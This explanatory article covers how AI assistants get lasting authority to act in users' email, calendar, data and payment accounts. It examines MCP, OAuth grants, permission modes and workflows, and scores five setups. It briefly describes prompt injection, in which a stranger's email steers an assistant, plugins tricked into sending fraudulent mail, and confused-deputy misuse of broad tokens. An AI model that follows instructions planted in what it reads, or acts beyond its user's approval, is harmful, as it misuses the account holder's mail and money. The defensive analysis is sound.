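# Connecting AI assistants to email, calendars, databases and payments without a security review

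## How do people connect an AI assistant to their accounts?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. On its own, the model produces only text, so a user who asks it to move a meeting gets a list of steps to carry out in the calendar. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user in this situation as the model's hands. A connector, which vendors also call an app or a plugin, is a ready-made link that lets the assistant itself read from or act in an outside service. Each operation that a connector offers is a tool, such as "search mail" or "create event". Some tools only read, while others perform write actions, which change something outside the conversation by sending, editing, deleting, sharing or paying.

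A hypothetical freelance designer works alone and has an assistant that reads her inbox, her calendar and a table of customers with their rates and unpaid invoices. The assistant can also send mail, change the calendar and the table, and make payments. Each new email starts it, so she doesn't have to open a chat window. An event or time that starts an assistant without a new request from the user is called a trigger. Her setup is the combination of the assistant, its connections, its settings and this trigger. She put it together herself from parts, which she could have got in four ways.

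### Four ways to connect

The easiest way is to switch on a connector inside a chat assistant. For Gmail in Claude, Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes the steps as opening the connectors menu, finding Gmail in the directory, signing in with Google and granting the permissions. This takes a few minutes and works on the free plan. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can then search, read, draft, send, reply to and forward email; create or delete calendar events and answer invitations; and share or trash files in Google Drive. ChatGPT has a similar procedure but uses different terms. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* defines an "app" as the link to the outside service and a "plugin" as a package that may hold one or more apps.

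One reason to connect several accounts is that the assistant can combine information from them. A journalist who tried five connectors for Tom's Guide's *I connected Claude to my daily apps* asked Claude to plan her day from her unread mail, project notes and calendar. Claude found two unanswered questions in the mail, fetched the background from a document and put the work in a free two-hour gap. She wrote that she would not have bothered with the sign-in screens just to get the occasional email summarised, and that the time saved came from having everything in one conversation.

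If the directory has no connector for a service, a user can add a custom server that speaks the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Assistants use MCP to discover and call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a particular service's tools through MCP, and anyone can write one. In Claude, the user enters a name and the server's web address, checks the sign-in settings and clicks "Add". Anthropic allows one custom server on the free plan. Its documentation has warned that custom servers connect Claude to unverified services and let it act in them. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a similar form, with a risk warning and a box the user must tick before the server goes live. OpenAI is stricter about who may use custom servers. Individual Pro subscribers can use them only to read data, and write actions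 require a Business, Enterprise or Edu plan.

Automation platforms such as Zapier, Make and n8n predate today's AI assistants. Users build workflows without writing code by choosing a trigger and a series of steps from menus, and one of those steps can be a language model.

The newest way is the personal agent, an always-on assistant that works in connected accounts between conversations. Examples include Meta's Muse, Instinct, Grok Bot and OpenAI's dots. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* distinguishes them from chatbots by their triggers and schedules, their long memory of the user, and their ability to do tasks rather than just describe them. To let an agent do these tasks, users hand over credentials such as email logins and card details. The agent can also use a virtual mouse and keyboard, so it does not need a connector for every service. According to OpenAI's launch page,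 *dots のご紹介* (2026) ("Introducing dots"), each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots keep working when nobody has given them a task, but OpenAI restricts them to reading in that mode, The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI's Dots explained*. The same article observed that personal agents work best with broad access. A chat assistant can be useful with one connector, but an agent that has seen only the calendar has little to work with between conversations.

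### One request, followed through MCP

Suppose the designer types, "Reply to the client who asked about Thursday." The application she types it into is the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a scheme in which the host runs a separate client for each server. A client is a small piece of software inside the host that exchanges messages with its one server, which passes the requests on to the service. The designer's host therefore runs one client each for her mail, calendar, customer table and payment account.

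The host first gets a list of the available tools by having each client send its server a `tools/list` request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema that formally defines the tool's inputs. The mail server might return `search_messages`, `read_message` and `reply_to_message` (invented names). The host passes these descriptions to the model together with the designer's sentence.

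The model now selects a tool. Nobody has programmed a rule that "reply to the client" means a search, then a look at the calendar, then a message. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled": the model picks them according to the context and the user's words. It might begin with `search_messages` and the word "Thursday". The host hands this to the mail client, which sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request, and the server returns the matching messages. Say there are two. One customer asks whether Thursday at three would suit, and a print shop, also a customer, confirms a delivery on Thursday. From the text alone the model has to settle which of them "asked". If it takes the first, it may call the calendar server for Thursday's events, find the afternoon free, and produce a call like this one:

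```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "reply_to_message",
            "arguments": {"message_id": "18f2c",
                          "body": "Thursday at three suits me. See you then."}}}
```

Depending on the settings, the host may stop here at an approval step, where a person must agree before the action runs. Otherwise the mail server sends the reply and returns a result. If something fails, the result includes an error flag and an explanation, which the model can use to correct the call and try again. A server can also respond to a call by first asking for more input, such as a missing value or a confirmation. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, the head of product for the Supabase database service wants this for queries that would delete data.

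By design, a server should not be able to read the full conversation or look into another server. The mail server received a message number and some text to send, but no indication that the text depended on a calendar or that a payment account was connected to the same assistant. The host brings together the information from different accounts, and the model reads it all there.

MCP servers have handled even less of the task since July 28, 2026, when the protocol dropped sessions and the handshake between client and server that opened them. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's identity. If a server needs to link one call to the next, as with a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls.

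### One access grant, from the sign-in screen onward

Those calls work only if the mail service accepts them as coming from someone entitled to use the account. An access grant gives another program permission to use the account without its password. Most services handle access grants through a standard called OAuth.

When the designer clicks "Connect" for Gmail, her browser opens a Google page. She signs in there, so the assistant never receives her password. Google then shows her which program is requesting access and what it would be allowed to do. Each permission is called a scope and is written like a web address. For example, Anthropic's instructions for company administrators list `https://www.googleapis.com/auth/drive.readonly`, which only permits reading files in Google Drive. Reading and sending mail can also be permitted separately, but Anthropic tells users that Google's screen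 for the Claude connector mentions permission to send, so someone who only wants help with searching also agrees to sending.

After she agrees, Google issues an access token, a string of characters sent with each later request to Gmail. Google checks the token and its scopes before carrying out the request. The model does not need access to the token. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP*, which is otherwise critical of the protocol, counts keeping credentials separate from the chatbot as a technical advantage.

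Access tokens expire, often within hours. The service can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant's vendor exchanges for a new access token without asking the user to sign in again. In OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, a program usually requests a refresh token through a scope named `offline_access`. OpenAI tells people who configure custom servers to make this scope available, because otherwise ChatGPT may lose the connection when the original authorisation expires. With a refresh token, an assistant can still send an email in October using a sign-in from March. Assistants that start work while their users are asleep depend on this continued access.

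Granting an assistant access to an account is separate from choosing the settings inside the assistant. Privacy International describes two stages, connecting to a service and then permitting the chatbot to use the connection. According to OpenAI, a stricter permission setting in ChatGPT changes when the assistant asks before using its access but leaves the access in place. To remove the access, the user has to disconnect the app. Google also lists connected programs in its account settings, where the user can delete the connection.

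A grant can also limit which tools the model is given. The MCP standard allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, but does not require it to. Under a read-only grant, for example, the server may leave out a "send" tool.

Some connections do not use scopes of this kind. For iCloud Mail and Calendar, ChatGPT users enter an app-specific password, which Apple generates for one outside program. Personal agents can also sign in to websites with the user's own saved password. OpenAI and Meta both keep such passwords apart from the model, which protects the passwords. But a website that receives an ordinary login generally lets the agent do anything the account holder could do there, even though the site's owner has not approved the agent. Amazon blocked Muse on September 20, 2026, citing its terms of service.

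### A workflow, from trigger to action

A workflow on an automation platform uses the same kind of access grant, but a person decides the order of steps beforehand. The designer might build one for new enquiries by choosing "new email" as the trigger and signing in to her mail account. The platform then monitors the inbox and copies each new message's sender, subject and body into named fields. The next step sends the body to a language model with her prewritten instruction to decide whether the message is an enquiry and, if so, extract the customer's name and the date they want. A filter stops the workflow if the message isn't an enquiry. Otherwise, the last step writes the name and date into a new row of the customer table.

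Here the model fills in blanks. It cannot decide to check the calendar or pay an invoice, because the workflow has no such step, and the diagram shows every possible action. But a stranger's email still shapes the model's answer, which goes straight into the table. The contrast with MCP has also weakened, because automation platforms now sell agent steps, in which the model chooses among several tools, and chat assistants have added triggers.

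ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks are an example of the latter. Eligible users can have a task run whenever a new message arrives in Gmail or a Slack channel, or when there is activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. The task works within what the connected accounts allow and pauses if an action needs approval. If a user shares a task, the recipient runs an independent copy on their own accounts. This is close to the designer's setup except for payments, because OpenAI requires separate confirmation of each financial transaction made through a plugin. She could let the assistant pay through such a plugin, a workflow step, a custom server from her payment provider, or an agent that holds her card details. How much it can pay without her approval depends on which she chooses.

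### From trigger-action services to personal agents

In the early 2010s, IFTTT ("if this, then that") and Zapier began letting people who do not program link an event in one account to an action in another. A decade later, on March 23, 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that connected ChatGPT to other services, as BGR reported in *OpenAI announces plugins for ChatGPT, connecting the chatbot to other services* (2023). Zapier was among the first twelve outside developers of these plugins, along with firms such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack.

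Those plugins worked on the same principle as MCP. A developer supplied a file describing the service's functions, ChatGPT placed the description in the model's prompt, and the model called the functions as needed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* said the company expected open standards to follow. It also disclosed that testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent email and carry out prompt injection, in which an assistant follows text in an email, page or file as an instruction instead of treating it as data. OpenAI has since withdrawn that generation of plugins but still uses the term.

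Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced the standard on November 25, 2024. Anthropic complained that each new data source needed its own custom link. The first version was for people comfortable with configuration. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described servers as programs that the Claude desktop app ran on the user's own computer. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, among others.

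In 2025, AI companies built account connections into their products. Claude gained Gmail and Google Calendar integrations, which users connected by signing in to Google instead of configuring them. In July, OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT that, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025), could complete tasks for paying users.

Claude's Gmail connector went from reading email to acting on it in 2026. Anthropic's documentation had described the connector as read-only, unable to create, send or modify email. By the time Tom's Guide published *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, it could send, reply and forward. *Claude Gmail and Google Drive Connectors* (2026), from the software vendor Powerdrill, dates Anthropic's announcement to August 18. On July 9 OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can "take action across your apps and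 files", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* explains that its scheduled tasks can run once, repeat at set times or start when an event occurs. Muse followed on September 8 and dots on September 29. Personal agents had existed for some time, with Lindy dating from early 2024 and Manus from early 2025, but in 2026 Meta and OpenAI began offering them to their existing users.

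### Without a review

In a company security review, someone other than the builder examines a design before it goes into use. The reviewer asks what data the system can read, who outside the firm can put text into that data, which actions the system can take, and how to stop it. Business versions of the assistants include approval steps where such a review can take place. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must enable the Google connectors before members can sign in, and the firm's Google administrator may have to mark Claude as a trusted application. In ChatGPT workspaces, only administrators and owners can publish a custom server to their colleagues. ChatGPT then uses a snapshot of the server's tools, and later changes take effect only after an administrator accepts them.

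An administrator can approve all of this without reviewing it. Anthropic's business customers can now authorise a connector once for all employees, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) advertises "zero-touch setup" for everyone else. Still, the administrator is a second person with a reason to ask questions and the power to refuse.

The freelancer has no one else to check her setup. If she buys a business plan for herself and an assistant, she is also the administrator who is supposed to vet the server she wants to add. Vendors do inspect some of the parts, as OpenAI does with the apps in its approved registry, but no one at Google, OpenAI or her payment provider sees her particular combination. She signed in to Google for the mail, granted more permissions for the calendar and the table, entered a web address and ticked a box for the payment server, and filled in a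 short form for the trigger. Each screen covered a single connection, and none showed her that anyone who knows her email address can start an assistant that is able to make payments.

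## When does an assistant have standing authority to act?

Whether a stranger's email can lead the designer's assistant to make a payment depends on what the assistant can do without asking her. An assistant has access when it can reach an account, for instance to search a mailbox. It has authority when it can also change something there, for instance by sending a reply. It has standing authority when it can keep making such changes in someone's name without that person approving each one. "Authority" here means what the software can do, not whether a court would hold that the designer authorised a particular payment.

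A setup gives an assistant standing authority when it meets three conditions:

1. The access grant outlives the conversation.
2. At least one write action is available to the assistant.
3. No approval step stands before that action.

All three conditions have to hold for the same action, so whether a setup has standing authority depends on the action in question. For example, an assistant that can label mail freely but must ask before sending messages has standing authority only to label.

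Most connectors give the assistant lasting access once the user switches them on. Refresh tokens keep the connection active, and a service connected on the web is also available in Claude on the user's phone. According to Anthropic, Claude can then bring a connected app into a conversation without the user naming it. A user can switch a connector off for one conversation, but its access stays in place for the next. Some custom servers use a fixed credential, such as an API key, which the assistant sends with every request and which usually works until somebody revokes it. By contrast, when a user uploads a file by hand, the assistant gets one copy and no access to the account it came from.

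An approval step requires a person, so an assistant that only has to pass an automated check still acts without asking. A good automated check may protect users better than a tired human does, and Anthropic has published tests that favour the check. Using a better check improves how well the assistant is supervised, but does not add an approval step.

The test for standing authority doesn't require a trigger. An assistant can hold standing authority for months without using it until its user types a request. A trigger makes the assistant use that authority without being asked. A user can create one with a single sentence in a chat, because OpenAI lets some connected apps deliver events into an ordinary conversation. For example, the user can ask ChatGPT to follow a Slack channel and tell it what to do with relevant messages.

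A trigger can also exist without standing authority, as in a ChatGPT task that starts with a new email but waits for the user's approval before it acts. By contrast, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), a scheduled routine in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs with every credential the user has connected, and where automated approval is available, a classifier rather than a person approves its actions. A user who schedules one small chore may therefore give it far more access than it needs.

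### Scope, tools, settings and prompt

Four layers affect whether a write action goes ahead: the scope the service granted, the tools the connector offers, the permission setting inside the assistant, and the prompt. The service, the connector and the assistant's software each enforce their own layer, but nothing enforces the prompt.

The granted scope limits what the assistant can do. If the designer grants only read access, Gmail refuses a request to send, whatever she has chosen in the assistant. The assistant also cannot exceed her own permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, and a restriction set in Claude can only narrow them. Connectors that use a shared credential are the exception, because they can access whatever that credential can. If a two-person studio puts one key into a custom connector, both people's assistants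 get the key's full access, even if one partner never had a login of her own.

Some connectors request read-only scopes, so Privacy International's statement that connectors "require full access to the service they connect to" is too strong as a general claim. But scopes are coarse. Permission to send mail covers both a two-line reply to a client and a message to everyone in the address book. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, points out that OAuth has no mapping between its scopes and an agent's capabilities.

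Within the scope, an assistant can do only what the connector's tools allow. Anthropic lists 24 tools for the Gmail connector. Six only read, and the other 18 change something. Three of those 18 (`send_message`, `reply` and `forward`) directly send mail to other people. The rest save drafts, apply labels, mark spam, move messages to the trash and so on. One of them, `create_filter`, creates a rule that Gmail applies to mail arriving later. If a user approves one call to it, the resulting rule has no end date, even though the assistant must ask again before calling the tool again.

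Because the tools are separate, administrators and users can turn off the dangerous ones and keep the others. In a company, the owner of the Claude account can mark each tool "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and Anthropic tells administrators that blocking the write and delete tools makes a connector read-only. Individual users can also switch off specific tools. For ChatGPT business customers, OpenAI says that approving a wider scope at the connected service does not by itself make new actions available in apps that support control of individual actions.

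One drawback of this separation is that blocking sending inside Claude doesn't revoke the permission to send that the user gave Claude's Google connection. If she later lifts the block, Google doesn't ask her again, because nothing has changed in its records.

The permission setting controls whether the assistant asks before it uses a tool. In the two big chat products, an assistant's standing authority to act depends mostly on this setting. The products' settings differ enough that they are described separately below.

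An instruction in the prompt does not count as an approval step, however firmly the user words it. Many users write instructions such as "always show me the reply before you send it", and models mostly comply. But the instruction is only one of many pieces of text that influence the model's output, and no program stops the call if the model gets it wrong. Soldani distinguishes advisory guidance from enforced control and considers confusing the two the most persistent mistake in current practice. In his example, a file of project instructions for Claude Code expresses a preference, whereas a permission rule is a control.

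### ChatGPT's permission settings

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four options, which OpenAI still listed in late November 2026. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads app information or changes anything. Under "Allow read actions", it can read without asking but still asks before every change. Neither option gives standing authority, but "Allow all actions" does, because ChatGPT can then perform any supported action without asking again. OpenAI warns that this option carries elevated risk.

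"Allow low-risk actions" is harder to score. ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or fail. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review are sending an email or an invitation, creating or deleting a file, changing who can see something, buying something, and sharing health or financial details. These cover most of what the designer would worry about, but OpenAI gives no examples of low-risk changes, so she cannot tell in advance which changes ChatGPT will approve automatically. The safest reading is that this option grants standing authority over some minor write actions, but usually not over mail or money.

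OpenAI recently changed its permission labels. In July 2026, workspace administrators could choose "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" or "Never ask", which described when ChatGPT would interrupt. The new labels describe what it may do without interrupting, which makes it clearer how much authority each setting gives.

The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", so a user has to set it for an individual app or connected account, where it is available. A setting for one connected account doesn't carry over to another, so the designer could let ChatGPT act freely in a mailbox for newsletters and make it ask first in the one her clients write to.

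Users can also grant standing authority more quickly, while approving a single action. When ChatGPT needs approval, it shows a card with the proposed action and buttons to deny it or allow it once. The card may also offer "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow", which approve the action on the card and also apply to later ones. A user who only wants to send a reply can therefore change the approval terms for all supported future actions with the same click.

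OpenAI offers "Always allow" only on eligible personal accounts that the user connected explicitly. It isn't available as a lasting permission to members of a managed workspace, or at all for connections that are available automatically and actions that require additional safety review. However, a workspace administrator can get a similar result by setting "Allow all actions" for an individual app that supports it. If the designer buys a business plan, she may lose the "Always allow" button on the card but find the equivalent in her own administrator's menu.

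None of these settings revokes the access grant. If the designer switches from "Allow all actions" back to "Always ask", she ends the standing authority, but ChatGPT keeps its access to her mailbox. She can later restore the authority without seeing Google's sign-in screen.

Plugins that trade assets still need the user to confirm each transaction separately, on a screen that the financial provider controls. OpenAI writes that a saved permission "is not standing permission to trade". The provider asks for confirmation even if the user has told ChatGPT not to ask. This safeguard only covers payments made through such a plugin.

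### What happened to Claude's default for Gmail

Claude gained the ability to send email in August 2026. Tom's Guide reported that Claude sought approval by default before sending, replying to or forwarding a message, and its reviewer recommended keeping that setting. 9to5Google reported the same default and added that sending was limited to paid plans. Under that default, a newly connected mailbox did not give Claude standing authority over correspondence, because a person had to approve each message even though Claude had lasting access and could send mail.

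In late October, Anthropic said without qualification that Claude by default asks before sending messages. By late November, it had limited that default to use "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send a message without asking unless an automated check flags it as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

The three words matter because of a second change. In an October 22 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in "most Claude apps" on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week, but did not name the apps. Where the change has arrived, a subscriber who connected Gmail in August and has changed no settings since could open a new conversation in November and find that Claude no longer has to ask. Claude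 would then have standing authority over her correspondence, though she never chose to grant it.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, written for the version of Claude that operates a web browser, describes three modes. In Manual mode, Claude pauses before each action. In Auto mode, it keeps working while an automated check reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. In Skip mode, Claude neither pauses nor has its actions checked, and Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks in which the user trusts every connector, file and app involved. Auto and Skip both meet the condition that no person has to approve each action, although the automated check in Auto can still block one.

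The mode also interacts with the permission on each tool. go9x's *What Are Claude Connectors?*, a vendor's beginner guide, shows that users can set the same three permission levels as company owners, for one tool or a whole group. A training page, *2.2 Modes and Governance*, describes how these levels combine with the modes. It says that a tool marked "Always allow" runs without asking even in Manual mode, while in Auto mode reading goes through and Claude decides about writing and deleting. Neither page comes from Anthropic's own documentation, so the details deserve some caution. If they are right, Manual mode alone does not guarantee that Claude will ask, and someone who wants to approve every email must also check the permission on the sending tools. Anthropic suggests either using Manual mode or setting the tool to "Always ask" where that option exists.

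### Workflows have no question to switch off

On an automation platform, a user can create standing authority without ever seeing the words "always allow". The designer's workflow for new enquiries uses connections that the platform stored while she was building it. Once she publishes the workflow, it adds a row for each new enquiry. Its access persists, and nobody approves each write because she didn't include an approval step.

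Some chat assistants ask for approval unless the user turns this off, whereas in workflow tools the user has to add an approval step. Zapier, Make and n8n have all offered steps that pause a run until somebody responds, at least on some plans, but a workflow will run without one. If a user forgets about approval, the chat assistant will ask her too often, and the workflow will act without asking.

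Publishing a workflow arguably counts as approving its actions if every step is fixed. A builder who has chosen "add a row with the sender's address" knows what she has agreed to, and asking her before every row would defeat the purpose of automating the task. The argument is weaker when a language model fills in the row, because she has approved adding the row but not what the model will put in it. It is weaker still for an agent step, because she has approved only the list of tools the model may choose from, not the kind of action it will take.

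When people share an assistant or a task, it may be unclear whose account it should act through. ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks avoid this problem because the recipient of a shared task runs a copy on her own connections. For Workspace Agents, which a company's staff build for each other in ChatGPT, OpenAI lets the builder decide which app actions are available and when users must approve them. Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for building agents without programming, has let the maker choose whether a connected tool runs on the maker's credentials or those of the person chatting. If it runs on the maker's, a colleague can trigger actions in the maker's account without ever having signed in to it.

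That last arrangement shows why the definition refers to *that person's* approval. Even if the colleague confirms each message, it goes out in the name of the maker, who has not agreed to that particular message. The agent therefore has standing authority to send mail in the maker's name. Someone who builds an agent for a small team and lets it use her own mail account may never be asked about anything it sends.

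### Five setups scored

The table applies the test to five setups. For the freelance designer, it assumes that she has set her tools to run without confirmation and that her payment provider's server doesn't require confirmation either.

| Setup | Grant outlives the conversation | Write action available | No approval step | Standing authority | Can start unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with Gmail, Manual mode, sending tools set to ask | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
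| Claude with Gmail, Auto mode, no approval required for sending | Yes | Yes | Yes (automated check only) | Yes, over mail | No |
| ChatGPT task started by new mail, set to "Allow read actions" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, but it waits before any change |
| Published workflow that files enquiries in a table | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over new rows | Yes |
| The freelance designer's assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over mail, calendar, table and payments | Yes |

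All five have lasting access and at least one write action, as does almost any connector that does more than search. They differ in the approval column. The two Claude rows use the same Google account, scopes and tools, and their results differ only because of two settings inside Claude, the mode and the permission on the sending tools.

The workflow and the designer's assistant get the same marks but differ greatly in what they can do. The workflow can only add a row to one table, so a bad email can do little more than put a wrong name there. The designer's assistant chooses among all its tools on every run. The designer could reduce its authority by setting only the payment tool to ask for her approval. The assistant would still answer clients at night, and payments would wait until morning.

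### Hard cases

Many cautious users let an assistant write email drafts but not send them. Saving a draft is still a write action, because it changes the mailbox, so the assistant has standing authority over the drafts folder. It has no such authority over correspondence, since the user still has to open the draft and press "Send", which works as an approval step outside the assistant. This holds only while the sending tools are off or set to ask. If sending is available in Auto mode, a user who merely asks for drafts is relying on the model not to send them.

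Calendar access is harder to classify. The name `create_event` suggests a private diary entry, but Anthropic lists managing attendees among the things Claude can do in Google Calendar. Creating an event with a guest can email that person an invitation with a title and description the model wrote. An assistant that can edit the calendar without approval can therefore reach outsiders even if the user has blocked every sending tool in Gmail. OpenAI rightly groups invitations with emails and messages in its examples of riskier actions. The test should count calendar edits as authority over the user's own time unless they involve guests, in which case they count as authority to contact people.

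Read-only access to a bank account fails the test because it includes no write action, however long the grant lasts and however often a schedule starts the assistant. The assistant can add up last month's spending every Sunday night, but it cannot move money. OpenAI separates reading financial data from trading in its own products. Its Finances feature connects financial data for insights and planning, while the plugins that can trade are separate and have the confirmations described above.

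Read-only access can still leak private information. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use relevant information from connected apps to inform its web searches, so something from a private account can shape a query that leaves the conversation. An assistant that can only read a bank balance can also send it to someone if it has a mail connector. The definition of standing authority deliberately excludes such leaks. It covers acting in someone's name, and nearly every connection would count if it also covered everything an assistant might reveal.

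Another difficult case is a user who approves a plan instead of each action. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, Manual mode begins with a plan that names the websites Claude will visit and the approach it will take. After the user accepts it, Claude acts on its own within those bounds, though it still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. This permission ends with the task, so it is better to call it delegated authority than standing authority. The option "Always allow actions on this site" outlasts the task. Even then, Claude still asks before a few actions, such as entering sensitive information into a page, and Anthropic prohibits some actions in every mode, including purchases. Someone who picks that option for a webmail site gives Claude much the same lasting authority as they would by connecting a mail account and letting Claude send messages without approval.

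### Ambient authority

The older computer security term "ambient authority" covers part of this. A program has ambient authority when its requests succeed because of the account it runs under, without any proof that someone permitted the particular action. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper "The Confused Deputy" describes the classic problem. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where it saved their debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to the file, even though the user did not, and it could not detect that the compiler was using that permission to carry out the user's request.

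An assistant's calls look much the same to the service that receives them. The reply to the client about Thursday consisted of a message number and a sentence of text, and the access token sent with it allowed any action within its scope. Gmail can verify that the token permits sending, but not that the designer wanted this message sent, or whether the idea came from her or from an email the assistant had just read.

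Ambient authority and standing authority overlap but are not the same. A Claude session uses the same broad token in Manual and Auto mode, so from Gmail's side the authority is equally ambient in both. In Manual mode, the approval card ties that permission to one particular message. Without the card, that link depends on the model's judgement and perhaps an automated check.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a tighter arrangement in which, each time someone passes authority on, the recipient should get a narrower set of permitted actions. They judge that OAuth handles a single handover from a user to a program well but lacks a way to chain several, as when an agent passes part of a task to another agent. They also report that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while the others run them on shared keys or people's credentials. Those organisations are companies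 with identity departments, whereas a freelancer who clicks "Connect" routinely lends the assistant her own identity.

The trading plugins come closest to narrow permission, because the provider asks about each transaction and the answer applies only to that transaction. Google offers no email scope limited to a single reply to a single client, so the designer's permission is narrowed to one message only if the assistant asks her first, and she can turn that question off.

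## How often do users give an assistant this authority?

OpenAI and Anthropic hold each user's permission settings, and outsiders cannot see them. Researchers and companies have instead counted things such as published tools, the connectors and agents people use, and survey answers. Most of these counts are better evidence of what assistants can do than of what users let them do without asking.

### What the available tools can do

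Stein (2026) collected the tools that public MCP servers offer to assistants for *How are AI agents used?*, a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Stein searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, servers that nobody had starred and pages that were not servers, Stein kept 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

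A language model then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the assistant, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Human checkers with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 tools each without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 81 per cent of the time. Action tools roughly match what the previous sections called write actions, but also include logging in, running code and clicking in a browser, which sometimes change nothing. By this measure, 36 per cent of the published tools were action tools and about half only read data.

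Publishing a tool takes little effort, so Stein also looked for signs of use. Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to packages on NPM and PyPI, two public software libraries that publish download counts. Measured by downloads, action tools made up 27 per cent of use in November 2024 and 65 per cent in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Much of the increase came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

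However, downloads don't measure how often an assistant calls a tool. Stein counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If someone installs a mail server with four tools that read and six that write, the six count as action tools in use, even if the assistant only ever searches the mailbox. A programmer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine every morning can add a download each time. The data also leave out remote servers and the connectors that users switch on inside Claude or ChatGPT, which is how most people without programming experience would connect an account. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

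The kinds of software downloaded fit that warning. Servers for software development and other IT work received 90 per cent of downloads, while tools that Stein matched to office and administrative occupations accounted for about 1 per cent. Stein also looked at usage counts from Smithery, which include remote servers, and found an IT share of 80 per cent. The freelance designer, with her inbox and customer table, belongs to a small minority in both counts. Still, developers' habits can be an early sign of what other people will do. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar connectors in April and August 2025 respectively.

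Stein also counted payment servers, and found 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. *How are AI Agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute blog post about the same project, gives 46 and "over 1,200" for a count that ends a month earlier. In Stein's count, the number of payment servers rose about 34-fold over the thirteen months, roughly in line with the rise of about 36-fold in public tools. Some of these servers may be unable to make payments. Stein describes them as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers "with any tools for payments", and the scale behind it starts with servers that only display invoices or past transactions.

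PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* comes closer to the designer's situation, because it covers the connectors listed inside the two chat products. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI tools to businesses, tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. At the end, 46 per cent of ChatGPT's connectors and 55 per cent of Claude's had at least one tool that could write. ChatGPT's share had risen from 38 per cent in mid-May, while Claude's had barely changed. Less than a third of the individual tools in either product could change anything, and the rest could only read. OpenAI had marked 2,415 of ChatGPT's tools as destructive, meaning that they can delete or overwrite something.

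About half of the connectors on offer therefore cannot give an assistant standing authority, whatever permission setting the user picks. The share of users in that position could be lower, because the directory lists each connector once, however many people use it, and popular connectors tend to have tools that can change data. Slack, Google Drive and Dropbox all have such tools.

### Tools that arrive after the user has signed in

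The tools in a connector can change after the user has switched it on. During PromptArmor's six-week study, 931 of the 2,517 connectors (37 per cent) changed. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live and rewrote 1,127 of the descriptions that guide a model's choice of tool. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools that create, edit or delete, and twelve individual tools went from reading to writing.

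Dropbox's connector changed more than most, growing from eight tools to 24 over the period. The number that could write rose from three to ten, and four of the 24 were destructive. Slack's connector gained tools to create channels, invite people, and edit or delete messages. The Google Drive connector, which could already write, gained tools to delete, share, upload and overwrite files.

An assistant's authority can therefore grow without any new decision by the user. Suppose the designer connects her file storage to ChatGPT in May, when the connector can search and upload, and sets it to "Allow all actions" because she is tired of confirming uploads. In June the vendor adds a tool that deletes files. OpenAI describes that setting as covering any supported action, so it would presumably cover the new tool. ChatGPT would then have standing authority to delete her files, though she was never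 asked about deletion.

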